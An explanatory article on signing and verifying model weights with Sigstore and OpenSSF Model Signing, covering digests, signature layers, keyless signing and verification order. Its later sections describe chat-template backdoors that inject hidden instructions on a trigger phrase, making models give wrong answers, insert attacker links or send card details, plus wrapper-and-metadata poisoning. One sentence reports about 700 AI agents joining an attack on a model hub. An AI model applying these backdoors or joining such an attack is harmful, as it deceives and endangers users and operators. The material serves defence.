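# Signed model weights and verification at load time

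## What does a signature on a model file establish?

Model signing is the use of digital signatures to show who released a machine-learning model and whether anyone has changed its files since. The developer runs a signing program on the finished files and publishes the resulting signature. Anyone who later obtains the files can use a verification program to check them against the signature, ideally just before loading the model into memory. Operating systems and package managers have checked signatures on ordinary software for decades, but the technique came to AI models late. In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of an open-source library for signing models, developed jointly with the chipmaker Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

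Signing matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone who uses a model only through the developer's website has no file to check. Companies can also sign models that stay inside their own networks, where one team trains a model and another deploys it.

### The files in a model release

A model release is the set of files that a developer publishes together as one model. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers. A tokenizer splits text into the units that the model processes, and a chat template formats a conversation as a single text, in the same form used in training. Some releases also include code.

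Weights come in several file formats, which differ in what else a file can contain. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, saves weights by default with pickle, Python's general method for writing objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. The instructions can call other functions, so opening the file can run whatever code someone has put into it. Newer versions of PyTorch block most such calls unless the user turns the block off. Google counts this among the ways to attack a model, since an attacker can inject code into the file without changing the weights.

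Safetensors, a file format from the company Hugging Face, has no place for executable instructions. A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers and a short header with their names, types and shapes. The tokenizer, configuration and chat template are in separate files.

GGUF, a binary format made for the GGML software library, is common among people who run models on their own computers. According to GGML's specification, the format loads quickly and keeps everything needed to load a model in a single file. Ding explains in *The GGUF Model Format* that a GGUF file, unlike a safetensors file, stores the tokenizer configuration, architecture parameters and chat template with the weights. The template is a small script in a templating language called Jinja2, and NobodyWho, a project for running models locally, documents where it is stored in the file's metadata. A signature over a GGUF file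 therefore covers the template, whereas someone could rewrite the template used with a safetensors file without invalidating that file's signature.

### Digests, keys and signatures

Every signature scheme for models starts from a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is a one-line configuration file or a hundred gigabytes of weights. It pads the input to a whole number of blocks, combines the first block with a fixed starting value, and then combines each later block with the previous result. The last result is the digest. Because each step depends on all the steps before it, changing a single bit anywhere in the file gives, for all practical purposes, a different digest.

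*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper about verifying models on graphics processors (GPUs), lists two properties that a hash function used for signing needs. It must be hard to find two inputs with the same digest (collision resistance), and hard to find an input that produces a given digest (preimage resistance). Swapping a released model for another is closely related to the preimage problem, because the substitute must have the same digest as an existing file. For SHA-256, finding a match by trying random inputs would take on the order of 2^256 attempts. Collision resistance matters when the developer is dishonest, because a developer who could make two models with the same digest could submit the harmless one for review and ship the other.

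Anyone can compute a digest, so a digest alone doesn't identify who issued a file. A signature links the digest to a signer through a key pair. The signer keeps the private key sk secret and gives out the public key pk. To sign a file m, the signer computes the digest d = H(m) with a hash function H, then computes and publishes the signature s = Sign(sk, d). A recipient whose file m′ may differ from the original computes d′ = H(m′) and runs Verify(pk, d′, s). The result is "valid" only if s was made with the matching private key over that same digest. The slow public-key arithmetic therefore runs on 32 bytes rather than on the weights. Gan and Ghodsi describe this procedure in Sigstore, a set of free tools and services for signing software, which can use the elliptic-curve algorithm ECDSA for the signing step. In practice, the program first puts the digest in a small structured record, which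 has room for file names and other details, and signs the record.

A signature can be embedded in the file it covers, as in a signed PDF, or detached, meaning stored in a separate file. An embedded signature cannot cover its own bytes, so the file format must reserve a space for it and the verifier must skip that space. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a detached format, which can also cover many files at once. It explains that a detached signature lets users verify a model without modifying or repackaging it. Digests that other people have already recorded stay correct, and loaders (the programs that read model files into memory) need no changes to open a signed model. However, a detached signature is easy to lose, because someone can copy the weights to another machine and forget the signature file, which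 leaves the copy unsigned.

### Why not just publish a hash?

Instead of signing a model, a developer could publish the SHA-256 digest of each file for users to check against their copies. The British government's code of practice for AI security calls for developers to release hashes of model components so that others can verify their authenticity, according to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has a similar requirement, according to AI News.

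Whether a hash is enough depends on where the user gets it. If the download page lists the hash beside the file, an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too, and the altered model will then pass the comparison. A hash from the same place as the file mainly catches accidental damage, such as a truncated download or a failing disk.

A digest can reveal tampering with a file if it reaches the user by a separate route. Mistral, a French AI developer, has released models by posting a magnet link, a short address for peer-to-peer downloads that contains a digest of the content. Strangers can then supply the data, and the user's software rejects any piece that does not match. To substitute a different file, an attacker would also have to change the developer's post. For that one file, the digest detects changes as well as a signature does, so it is reasonable to ask why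 anyone needs a signature.

Digests become harder to manage as releases accumulate, because each new or corrected file needs a new digest that must reach every user by a trustworthy route. With signatures, the user obtains one public key or account name by a trustworthy route and can use it to check everything the developer signs afterwards. The signatures can be stored on the same server as the weights, because an attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file. A program can do the whole check automatically.

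A signature still requires the user to trust the public key. A user who copies the key from the same page as the model is no better protected than with a hash from that page, since an attacker who controls the page can replace the file, the signature and the key together. An attacker can also delete the signature, which works unless the user's software refuses unsigned files. A hash matches exactly one file, whereas a key verifies everything its owner ever signed, including old versions that the developer has since withdrawn. A user who needs a particular version therefore still has to pin its digest or check a version label inside the signed record.

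Sigstore adds a public log of signing events, which a bare hash lacks. Google argues that the log lets anyone audit signatures on malicious files, and that it rules out attacks in which different users receive different versions of the same model. The second claim is a little too strong, because the log reveals a second version only if someone checks for it.

### From the training run to memory

A developer might train a model, sign it and upload it to a hub, a website that stores and distributes models. A company then downloads the model, keeps it on disk and loads it whenever a server starts. An attacker could interfere at any of these steps. According to Google, the attacker might change the weights slightly, build in new behaviour that appears only on particular inputs, or plant code in the saved file.

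A signature can't be used to detect interference that happened before signing. If someone poisoned the training data or sabotaged the training run, the developer signs the damaged weights and every later signature check succeeds. Google says explicitly that its guarantee to users holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. The developer can at least shorten the interval between training and signing. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, computes the digest and signs it on the GPU while the weights are still there, either at the end of training or whenever the developer saves an intermediate copy.

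Insiders are part of the reason for signing so early. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, and attribute such attacks to the lack of an authenticity check. That explanation is right for an insider who alters a model after it is signed, but doubtful for one who interferes with training, because the output of a sabotaged run is the first version anyone could sign.

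The threat model in Gan and Ghodsi covers an adversary who might alter the model in transit, on a compromised hub, or on the user's own storage. A signature check at load time would detect a change made in any of these places, though it adds more protection in some than in others.

An attacker between the two machines may change a model file on its way to or from the hub. Encrypted web connections already prevent most of this. The signature also protects the file when a company's proxy or a third-party mirror handles it along the way.

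An encrypted connection does not protect the user if the hub's server is sending the wrong file. The same problem arises when any web address gets a new owner. Gan and Ghodsi point to work by Carlini and colleagues on published datasets, in which anyone who acquired an expired domain name could replace the data at the old links. Hubs do get breached. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluator METR, found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which runs a leading model hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

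A signature check can only detect changes made before it runs. A company that verifies a model only once, on the day of the download, will not notice if an employee or malware changes the stored copy a month later. For this reason, Gan and Ghodsi say that users should ideally verify a model before every use. Google also recommends checking before any use, including when uploading a model to a hub, selecting it for deployment or using it as the starting point for further training.

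A team that fine-tunes a model, training it further for a narrower task, changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. The team has to verify the model it received before training, then sign the fine-tuned version. Users of the fine-tuned model rely on the team to have verified the original.

A signature protects the weights only until they are loaded into memory. Gan and Ghodsi's threat model excludes an attacker who changes the weights in a running server. They also assume that the signing machine, the verifying machine and the system that ties keys to identities can all be trusted. These assumptions matter because an attacker who controls the user's machine can replace the verifier with a program that always reports success, and a thief with the developer's private key can sign anything. Gan and Ghodsi suggest that secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that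 other software cannot read or alter, could reduce the need to trust the user's machine.

### Integrity, authenticity and safety

A successful check establishes integrity, meaning the bytes are the ones the signer signed, and authenticity, meaning the signer is a known party. A matching digest from an anonymous uploader or a valid signature from a stranger establishes only integrity, so the verifier has to know whose signature to expect. In the tool that Maruseac and colleagues describe, a user who verifies a Sigstore signature supplies the expected identity and the login provider that vouches for it. If the program accepted any valid signature, an attacker could sign an altered model under another account and pass the check.

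A failed check is harder to interpret than a successful one. Maruseac and colleagues write that a model that fails the check "may have been altered or is untrusted". Their caution is justified, because the check also fails if the download was interrupted, the wrong public key was used, or a colleague edited a configuration file for good reasons.

A signature does not establish that a model is safe, because no step of the procedure tests whether it behaves harmlessly. The hash function processes the weights as bytes and would treat random numbers the same way. A developer can sign a harmful model, either knowingly or without realising that something went wrong in training. Google describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights". Users cannot judge a model by reading its weights, so they rely on the reputation of whoever produced it. Google also writes that signing during training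 and verifying at every step guarantees that each user can trust the model, but this is true only in the sense that the user can be confident of having the developer's file. Trust in the developer has to come from somewhere else, such as published evaluations or past experience with its models. Similarly, a valid signature on a pickle file identifies who signed the code inside it but does not show what that code will do.

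## How is a model made of many large files signed as one artifact?

A developer who releases a model as a single weights file can sign it like any other download. Cosign, Sigstore's command-line signing program, treats the file as a blob, meaning bytes in any format. It signs the file's SHA-256 digest and writes a detached signature, which the recipient checks by running cosign with the public key.

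Cosign leaves little to configure. According to Debian's *README.md* for version 2.6.2, it generates only ECDSA keys on the P-256 curve and uses only SHA-256. Chainguard, a software security company, shows how to do the same signing by hand with OpenSSL, a general cryptography program. One command signs the file's digest and another verifies the signature. Chainguard then records the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. The log entry needs only the digest, the signature and the public key, so the developer never uploads the weights to the log.

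A blob signature is enough for a GGUF release that keeps the weights, tokenizer and chat template in one file. Most large models are split across many files, partly because hubs limit file sizes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reports that Hugging Face recommended files of around 20 GB and refused any above 50 GB. Under those limits, a 700 GB model would need at least 14 weights files, or about 35 at the recommended size, plus its configuration and tokenizer.

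### Separate signatures and single archives

The developer could sign each file separately with cosign, but nothing would tie the files to each other. Suppose the developer publishes two versions of a model this way, each with a configuration, a tokenizer and a weights file. Someone running a mirror could assemble 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different sets of three files, all with valid signatures, although the developer released only two of them. With k versions of n files, there are k^n such sets. They could also leave a file out, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. Red Hat likewise objects that users can mix signed files and end up with components that do not work together.

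Signing the whole release as a single archive would solve the mixing problem. Red Hat objects that a small edit to a configuration file would force the developer to re-sign and redistribute the entire archive, and that a user who needs only some of the files would have to download all of them. These are good reasons to keep the files separate. Red Hat also wrongly claims that verifying one large signature requires loading the entire model into memory. A hash function can process a file in small pieces, and the model-signing library that Red Hat describes reads 1 MB at a time by default, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*.

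The usual solution is to leave the files as they are, list them with their digests, and sign the list. Changing any file still requires a new signature, but users who already have the weights need to download only the changed file and the new signature.

### The layers of an OMS signature

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing such a list. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the project's library, model_signing, in April 2025, and Maruseac and colleagues published the format as a specification on June 25. The latest version listed on the package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is 1.1.1, released on October 10, 2025. The page still classifies the package as alpha software, although Sigstore's *Releases* describes the interface as stable since 1.0.

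An OMS signature is a set of nested records. The innermost is the manifest, which lists the path and digest of each file in the model's directory. The library computes the digests with SHA-256 unless the developer selects BLAKE2 or BLAKE3. By default, it skips git's own files and stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link (a file that only points to another file).

The library puts the manifest into a statement that follows in-toto, an open standard for signed claims about software. A statement has a subject, which identifies what the claim is about, and a predicate, which contains the claim. Two other fields give the statement format's version and the predicate's type. The in-toto specification requires programs to match subjects purely by digest, so a subject's name is only a label.

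Published descriptions of OMS differ on whether each file is a separate subject or the whole model is a single subject. Sigstore's package page and Red Hat both describe one subject per file, consisting of the file's path and digest. Developers working on the code describe a single subject for the whole model. ralphbean's GitHub discussion, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, calls it the model's root hash. puerco (2025), who proposed a command for printing this root digest, writes that signing uses the same value as the subject.

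The current layout has a single subject and lists the files in the predicate. The other account dates from experimental versions. The package's pre-1.0 page, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, has the same sentence about subjects next to an older predicate type. Sigstore apparently updated the type but not the sentence.

The library computes the root digest r from the file digests:

r = SHA-256(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ dₙ)

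Here d₁ to dₙ are the digests of the n files, in alphabetical order of their paths, and ‖ means joining them end to end. With SHA-256, each digest is 32 bytes long, so a model of 40 files gives 1,280 bytes to hash. The predicate also records the settings the verifier needs in order to repeat the hashing, such as the hash function and, since version 1.1.0, the paths the signer chose to ignore.

Other signed records can use the root digest as a short reference to the model. ralphbean describes statements that have the root digest as their subject and cover how a developer built a model, which components it contains and how it performed in tests. In a related discussion, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that the model's own signature should not cover these records, because a company that added a test result to a shared file of records would then break the original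 signature. Leaving the records out lets someone delete one without invalidating the model's signature, so ralphbean recommends that users who need a particular record refuse models that lack it.

The next layer is an envelope in a format named DSSE, for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. It holds the statement and the signature together in one file. The signer does not sign the statement directly but a slightly longer string, the pre-authentication encoding (PAE):

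PAE = "DSSEv1" + space + length of type + space + type + space + length of statement + space + statement

The type is "application/vnd.in-toto+json", 28 characters long, and the statement is the exact bytes of the JSON text that the library produced. The documentation of e3-core, a Python library with its own DSSE code, describes the PAE as the content that is actually signed. hsiangjenli's tutorial *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* traces the procedure through the OMS code. The library converts the statement to JSON, builds the PAE, signs it with ECDSA, and stores the result in Base64, a way of writing bytes as plain text. The envelope also stores the statement in Base64, but the signature covers the bytes before that encoding.

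Including the type prevents an attacker from passing off a signed statement as a different kind of document. The lengths show where each part ends. The verifier checks the signature against the statement's exact bytes before parsing them, so two programs that format JSON differently can still agree on whether a signature is valid.

The outermost layer is the Sigstore bundle, a JSON file that contains the envelope and the other material needed to verify it. For keyless signing, according to Red Hat, this material is the certificate and the details of the log entry. For a certificate from another source, it is the certificate chain, and for a bare key, Red Hat lists the public key. Version 1.1.0 of the library warns about bundles that contain raw public key bytes, recommends signing those models again, and can match keys by hash instead. Whether the bundle contains the key or its hash, the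 user has to supply the trusted public key separately, because an attacker who rewrote the bundle could put any key in it.

The signature for a small release is a few kilobytes, whatever the size of the weights. It usually sits beside the model as a file named model.sig.

### Whole files, shards and tensors

By default, the library lists one digest per file in the manifest. It can also divide each file into consecutive 1 GB shards and list a digest for each. A 100 GB weights file then has 100 entries instead of one, which adds perhaps 20 KB to the signature. Sigstore offers shards mainly for speed, because a computer can hash several at once. Shards also make it possible to tell which gigabyte of a file failed a check. The library ignores the shard setting when a developer selects BLAKE3, because BLAKE3 already splits its work across processor cores.

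Sigstore says future releases could support hashing individual tensors, the named arrays of numbers inside a weights file. A developer could then split the same weights into a different number of files without changing the digests. However, weights files also contain data outside the tensors. In a GGUF file this includes the chat template, so if a manifest listed only tensors, anyone could change the template without invalidating the signature. The verifier would also have to parse each file format to find the tensors, whereas it can hash whole files or shards without parsing them. Hashing files or shards is therefore safer when a signature is meant to cover a complete release.

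The same model has a different root digest under each method, so two people can compare root digests only if they hashed the files with the same settings. The library avoids this problem during verification by reading the settings from the signed statement.

A developer can also sign a model stored in a container registry, a server for distributing packaged software. sampras343's *Model Transparency Go*, a version of the tool written in the Go programming language, describes signing the registry's list of digests without downloading the model. This saves time, but the developer is vouching for digests that the registry supplied. If someone has already replaced a file there, the developer will sign the replacement.

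### Keys, certificates and hardware tokens

Every signing method uses the same manifest and statement. The methods differ in where the private key is kept and how the verifier learns who owns it.

With a bare key, the developer gives users the public key without relying on an outside service. But if the private key is lost or stolen, every user has to get a new public key, and they can't tell from the old one that they need to.

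A certificate is a signed record that ties a public key to a name. The verifier needs a trusted root certificate and accepts keys whose certificates lead back to that root, so a company can issue new signing keys without contacting its users. In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users download a certificate from the NVIDIA catalog, then run the verification program on the model's directory. This certificate protects against a compromised catalog only if the user saved it earlier or compares it with a copy from elsewhere, as with a public key copied from a model's download page. Developers can also sign their own certificates, but these give about the same protection as a public key alone.

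A hardware token stores the private key and signs data on request without releasing the key. Version 1.1.0 of the library added support for PKCS #11, a standard way for programs to communicate with such devices. The developer specifies the device and key and supplies a PIN. Version 1.1.1 requires a key on one of three standard elliptic curves. sampras343's Go version also accepts RSA keys and lists compatible devices from small YubiKeys to Amazon's CloudHSM service. An attacker who breaks into the signing computer cannot copy the key but may be able to use it while the device is connected. The recipient verifies the signature with an ordinary public key and needs no special hardware.

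### Keyless signing

Keyless signing is the library's default, and Sigstore recommends it for every machine-learning pipeline. The signing program still uses a key but discards it within minutes, so the developer has no private key to store.

When the developer runs the signing command, the program hashes the model, then opens a login page for a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The provider then returns an identity token, a short record, signed by the provider, that identifies the account. This uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), the protocol behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. On a build server, where nobody is present to log in, the platform can issue a token for the job itself. The identity is then the path of the file that defines the job, sometimes including the code branch. A user can therefore accept models from a company's official release job and reject those an employee signed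 with a personal account.

The program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate for that public key. The certificate names the account and the provider that verified it, and expires after ten minutes. Fulcio also records the certificate in its own public log. The program signs the PAE with the private key, which it then no longer needs.

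Finally, the program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor. Rekor adds an entry, which nobody can later remove without detection, and returns a proof that the log contains it. The program saves the proof in the bundle.

A user can verify the model years after the certificate has expired because the log entry records when the signature was made, and the verifier checks that the certificate was valid at that time. If someone recovered the private key a week later, any new signature would have a time outside the certificate's ten-minute validity period, and the verifier would reject it.

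An insider with access to a company's signing account can obtain a valid signature for a new model, and users will accept it. The log makes the signing public, so the company can find out if it is watching. On its package page, Sigstore accordingly asks signers to monitor the log for their own identity. Sigstore also argues that easier monitoring prevents a rogue insider from passing off new models as the company's, which overstates what a log can do.

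The log may also permanently include the account's email address, as Cosign warns before signing. A company that does not want to publish its signing activity can run a private copy of Sigstore, which the library has supported since version 1.1.0. In Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, a preview build of the library, users register the private service once and then refer to it by its address.

With keyless signing, a developer has to protect an account instead of a key. Anyone who takes over the account can sign as the developer. Users also have to trust the login provider, Fulcio and Rekor. This is probably a good trade for a small team without experience in storing keys, but an organization that already runs its own certificate authority has less to gain.

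### The order of verification

To check a keyless signature, the user supplies the model's directory, the bundle, the expected identity and the expected issuer, meaning the login provider. The program then goes through these steps:

1. It parses the bundle and extracts the certificate, the log entry and the envelope.
2. It checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and logged it.
3. It compares the identity and issuer in the certificate with those the user supplied.
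4. It checks the proof that Rekor's log contains the entry, and that the signature dates from the certificate's ten-minute lifetime.
5. It rebuilds the PAE from the envelope, checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and confirms that the log entry belongs to this envelope.
6. It reads the statement, recomputes the root digest from the listed file digests, and stops if the result differs from the subject.
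7. It hashes the local files with the settings in the statement.
8. It compares the new manifest with the signed one, path by path.

With a bare key, the program goes straight from parsing the bundle to checking the signature with the public key that the user supplied.

The documentation in Sigstore's *model_signing* confirms that the library validates the signature before comparing the signed manifest with the local files. *Fuzz introspector* (2025), an automatically generated report on the library's tests, lists the calls in a compatible order, from the bundle through the certificate, identity and log entry to the manifest. hsiangjenli instead puts the root digest check last, but its position does not affect which models pass.

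Checking the signature before hashing the files matters because the statement determines which files the program hashes and which it ignores. An attacker who could alter the statement unnoticed could add a tampered file to the ignored list. The signature check is also quick, while hashing time is proportional to the model's size, so checking the signature first lets a program reject a forgery without reading the weights.

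Steps 2 and 3 need different information. To recognize Fulcio's certificates, the program uses Sigstore's trust root, a set of keys and certificates that it can download and update automatically, as Sigstore's *Security model* describes. The trust root applies to everyone who uses Sigstore, and anyone with a suitable account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so the program cannot use the trust root to determine which signer the user wants. VirtusLab's *Signing and Verifying Artifacts* likewise distinguishes the identity, which determines whom the verifier will accept, from the trust root, which determines who may vouch for that identity.

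The issuer is necessary because an account name means little unless the verifier knows which service checked it. IBM signs its Granite models as Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to specify both this address and its login provider. If another provider let a stranger register the same address without confirming that they owned it, the stranger's certificate would match the expected identity but not the issuer. hsiangjenli signed a model through GitHub and found that verification failed when the command named Google as the provider. Cosign also accepts patterns instead of exact values, which is useful for a company with many signing jobs, but a loose pattern may match an account that the company does not control.

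The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that users decide which identities they trust before they check any signature. If a user instead copies the signer's name from the bundle into the command, the check will succeed for whoever signed the file.

The program that runs the checks must also report their result correctly. Version 1.0.1 of the library fixed a bug in its command-line program, which could report a failed signature check and then say that verification had passed. It also returned the exit code for success, so a script that used this code to decide whether verification had passed would have loaded a tampered model.

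### An example with three files

Suppose a developer signs a directory containing config.json, model.safetensors and tokenizer.json. The library computes a digest for each file, c, m and t. It joins them in alphabetical order by file name and hashes the resulting 96 bytes to get the root digest, r = SHA-256(c ‖ m ‖ t). The statement has r as its subject and lists the three paths with their digests, which takes roughly a kilobyte. The developer signs the statement's PAE.

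If one byte of model.safetensors changes, the signature is still valid because it covers the statement in the bundle, which has not changed. Verification fails when the program hashes the weights and gets m′ instead of the m recorded in the statement. An incomplete download causes the same failure. IBM warns users to check that they have fetched the tensor files with Git LFS, because otherwise git leaves a short text file in place of the weights.

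If someone renames tokenizer.json to tokenizer_old.json, the contents and alphabetical order of the files stay the same, so the root digest is still r. A program that compared only root digests would accept the renamed copy, but the full comparison fails because the manifest lists tokenizer.json and the directory does not contain it. Any other signed record that refers to the model only by its root digest, such as a test result, would still match the renamed copy.

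Verification also fails if a file is removed, because the manifest still lists its path. When Red Hat deleted config.json from IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model, the program stopped with the error "Signature mismatch". Since version 1.1.0, the message has included details of the mismatch. Adding a file makes verification fail too, unless the user has told the program to ignore unsigned files. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, advises against using this option for production releases without a documented reason.

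An attacker who wants altered weights to pass verification therefore has to edit the manifest too. If the attacker replaces m with m′ in the list, the list no longer matches the root digest. The attacker can recompute the root digest without a key, but this changes the statement's bytes, so the developer's signature no longer matches its PAE. The attacker can then sign the new statement with another account and obtain a genuine certificate and log entry. Every cryptographic check and the comparison with the altered files now succeed. The program rejects the model only because the certificate contains the attacker's identity and the user specified the developer's.

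## Which files must the signature cover?

A signature protects only the files that the signer listed in the manifest, so the manifest needs to list every file that the loader reads. Signing the weights alone leaves out several small text files that the loader also reads, and anyone who can edit those can change how the model behaves without altering a single weight.

### What the smaller files control

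The configuration file determines how the loader arranges the weights into a network. Most careless edits to it stop the model from working, but changes to some settings, such as how the model represents word positions in a long text, have subtler effects. Many releases also have a file of generation settings, such as the default randomness of the output.

The tokenizer contains a vocabulary that assigns a number to each piece of text, and the model works only with the numbers. If someone swapped the numbers for "yes" and "no", the weights would still match their digests, but the model would receive each word in place of the other, and an answer of "no" would reach the user as "yes".

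An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices (leaving out a scaling factor). If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. People often publish adapters separately from the base model, so the base model's signature does not cover them and they need their own. The user has to verify both signatures, because an adapter's configuration usually identifies its base model by name instead of by digest, so the adapter's signature does not verify the base model's weights.

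Some releases include Python code, often because the model's design is too new for the standard libraries. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, executes this code only with the user's permission, but the code can then do anything the user's account can do. If the configuration refers to code in another repository, the signature covers the reference but not the code, which that repository's owner can change later. A developer can avoid this by copying the code into the release before signing.

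### Backdoors in the chat template

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how much an attacker can change by editing only the chat template. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, executes the template on every call. Templates can contain conditions, so an attacker can make one add a hidden instruction to the prompt whenever the user's message includes a trigger phrase.

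The altered template gives the model exactly the same text as the original for any conversation without the trigger, so testing the model will not reveal the change unless a test happens to contain the trigger. Checking the weights will not reveal it either, because they are unchanged. The attacker in this study only has to download a GGUF file, replace its template and publish the result on a hub.

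The study covered eighteen models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Fogel and colleagues ran each model with the original and the altered template, and with and without the trigger. In the first experiment, they asked 500 factual questions in each condition, and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. When the altered template and the trigger were both present, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 97% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B still answered 68% correctly. The attack generally worked better on models that follow instructions more reliably, although the study does not establish that this is the cause.

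In the other conditions, accuracy differed from the baseline by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and by 6 points for the most affected model, GPT-OSS-20B. The paper describes this as no measurable degradation on ordinary inputs. The differences probably come from adding the trigger phrase to questions under the original template, since the altered template doesn't change the prompt when the trigger is absent.

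In a second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a link chosen by the attacker. On average, models did so in 90% of replies when the link was visible, 81% when it was inside an HTML comment and 67% when it was in Base64. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80%, but the Base64 result is below that, as is the simple average of all three (79%).

The abstract also mentions four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), but the researchers ran only three of the eighteen models on all four. For those three, success rates on the other engines differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. The other models would probably behave similarly, because each engine applies the template before the model processes anything.

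An altered template can do more damage when the model controls an agent, a program that takes actions such as browsing or sending messages. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two agent benchmarks, in 3,868 runs. With the trigger present, Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's task in 61% of runs on the first benchmark and 83% on the second. Qwen3-8B did so in only 19% of runs on the first benchmark. Defences against malicious text in web pages and tool output made little difference, because the hidden instruction came from the template. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate on the second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

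The researchers also set up a shopping agent, which sent made-up card details to their server in all four trials that included the trigger. According to their reproduction notes, they gave the template to the inference engine as a separate file at startup. A signature over the GGUF file would not cover a template supplied this way, so a company that overrides the built-in template needs to protect the replacement file as well.

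The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face to test whether a hub would detect the changes. They report that the automatic security scans flagged none of them, and they show the clean result for one, a version of Phi-4. The scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, but the altered template was ordinary text using standard template features. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

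Restricting what templates can execute does not solve the problem. In 2024, developers fixed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, that let a template run arbitrary code on the user's machine. After that fix, a template can still add words to the prompt.

Verifying a trusted developer's signature over the whole GGUF file would detect the edit even if nobody recognized the added text as malicious. For files without such a signature, Fogel and colleagues published a tool that compares a template with the original and displays any differences. Such comparisons may be practical on a large scale because, as of April 2026, the group counted only 3,130 distinct templates among over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face. A hub could review that many templates and record their digests.

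But the comparison also flags legitimate changes. Companies edit templates to add their own instructions or safety rules, and the study found that combining a safety-oriented template with a similar system prompt made models refuse more malicious requests. A company that makes such an edit can sign the edited release under its own name, so that its servers accept only that version.

### Signing only part of a bundle

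Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested partial signing, among other defences, in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. Their attack uses two files that are often distributed with a model. The wrapper is code that builds the prompt and processes the model's reply, and the metadata file contains the wrapper's settings. The wrapper alters the reply only if it contains a hidden marker and its contents match digests in the metadata, so someone who inspects either file alone is less likely to notice anything wrong.

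For ethical reasons, the researchers used harmless alterations, mainly a visible banner added to the reply. They tested fifteen models and reported the main comparison of defences for five. The alteration succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases without a defence, and in 75% to 82% when the weights were signed but the wrapper and metadata file were not.

Even that reduction is hard to attribute to the signature. The attack does not change the weights, so their signature remains valid, and a valid signature does not affect the model's replies. Arif and colleagues attribute success rates below 100% to formatting, parsing and filtering, which may explain the difference. Signing the weights therefore probably gave no protection against this attack.

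The paper argues that signing the full bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks the attack "by construction". This claim is deduced rather than tested, but it is correct if an attacker changes the files after an honest developer has signed them. In the paper's attack, however, the attacker uploads a modified copy that users mistake for an official release, so users would also have to accept only the official developer's signature.

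The attack is less practical than the one on chat templates. The wrapper needs a secret key that is not in the published files, so someone has to supply it on the machine where the model runs. An attacker with that much access could probably alter the replies more directly. Partial signing is still weak, though, because a signature that covers only the weights would also fail to detect a simpler wrapper that needs no key.

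### Tensor digests and whole-file digests

A GGUF file combines weights and metadata, so checking only the weights requires a tool that can separate them. llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* computes one digest for each tensor and another for all the tensors together. Its documentation contrasts this with sha256sum, a standard program that hashes entire files. If someone corrects the model's description or updates its chat template, the sha256sum result changes but the tensor digests stay the same.

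This makes the tool useful for finding corruption. A user can first compare the digest for all the tensors and, if it differs, use the individual digests to find the damaged tensor. llama.cpp developers can catch errors in automated tests the same way. The tool can also derive an identifier from the tensors, which can be used to match the same weights in a database after a metadata update.

By default, the tool uses xxh64, a fast 64-bit hash that is suitable for detecting accidental corruption but was not designed to resist deliberate forgery. Users concerned about tampering have to select SHA-256 when they create the list of digests. The checking command uses the strongest hash in the list, but a list made with the default settings contains only xxh64.

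SHA-256 tensor digests are hard to forge, but they do not cover the template. Suppose a developer fixes a spelling mistake in a GGUF file's template, and an attacker adds a hidden instruction to the template in another copy. Both edits change the whole-file digest but leave the tensor digests unchanged, so neither kind of digest can distinguish the correction from the attack. The developer's signature on the corrected file can, because the attacker cannot sign the other copy in the developer's name.

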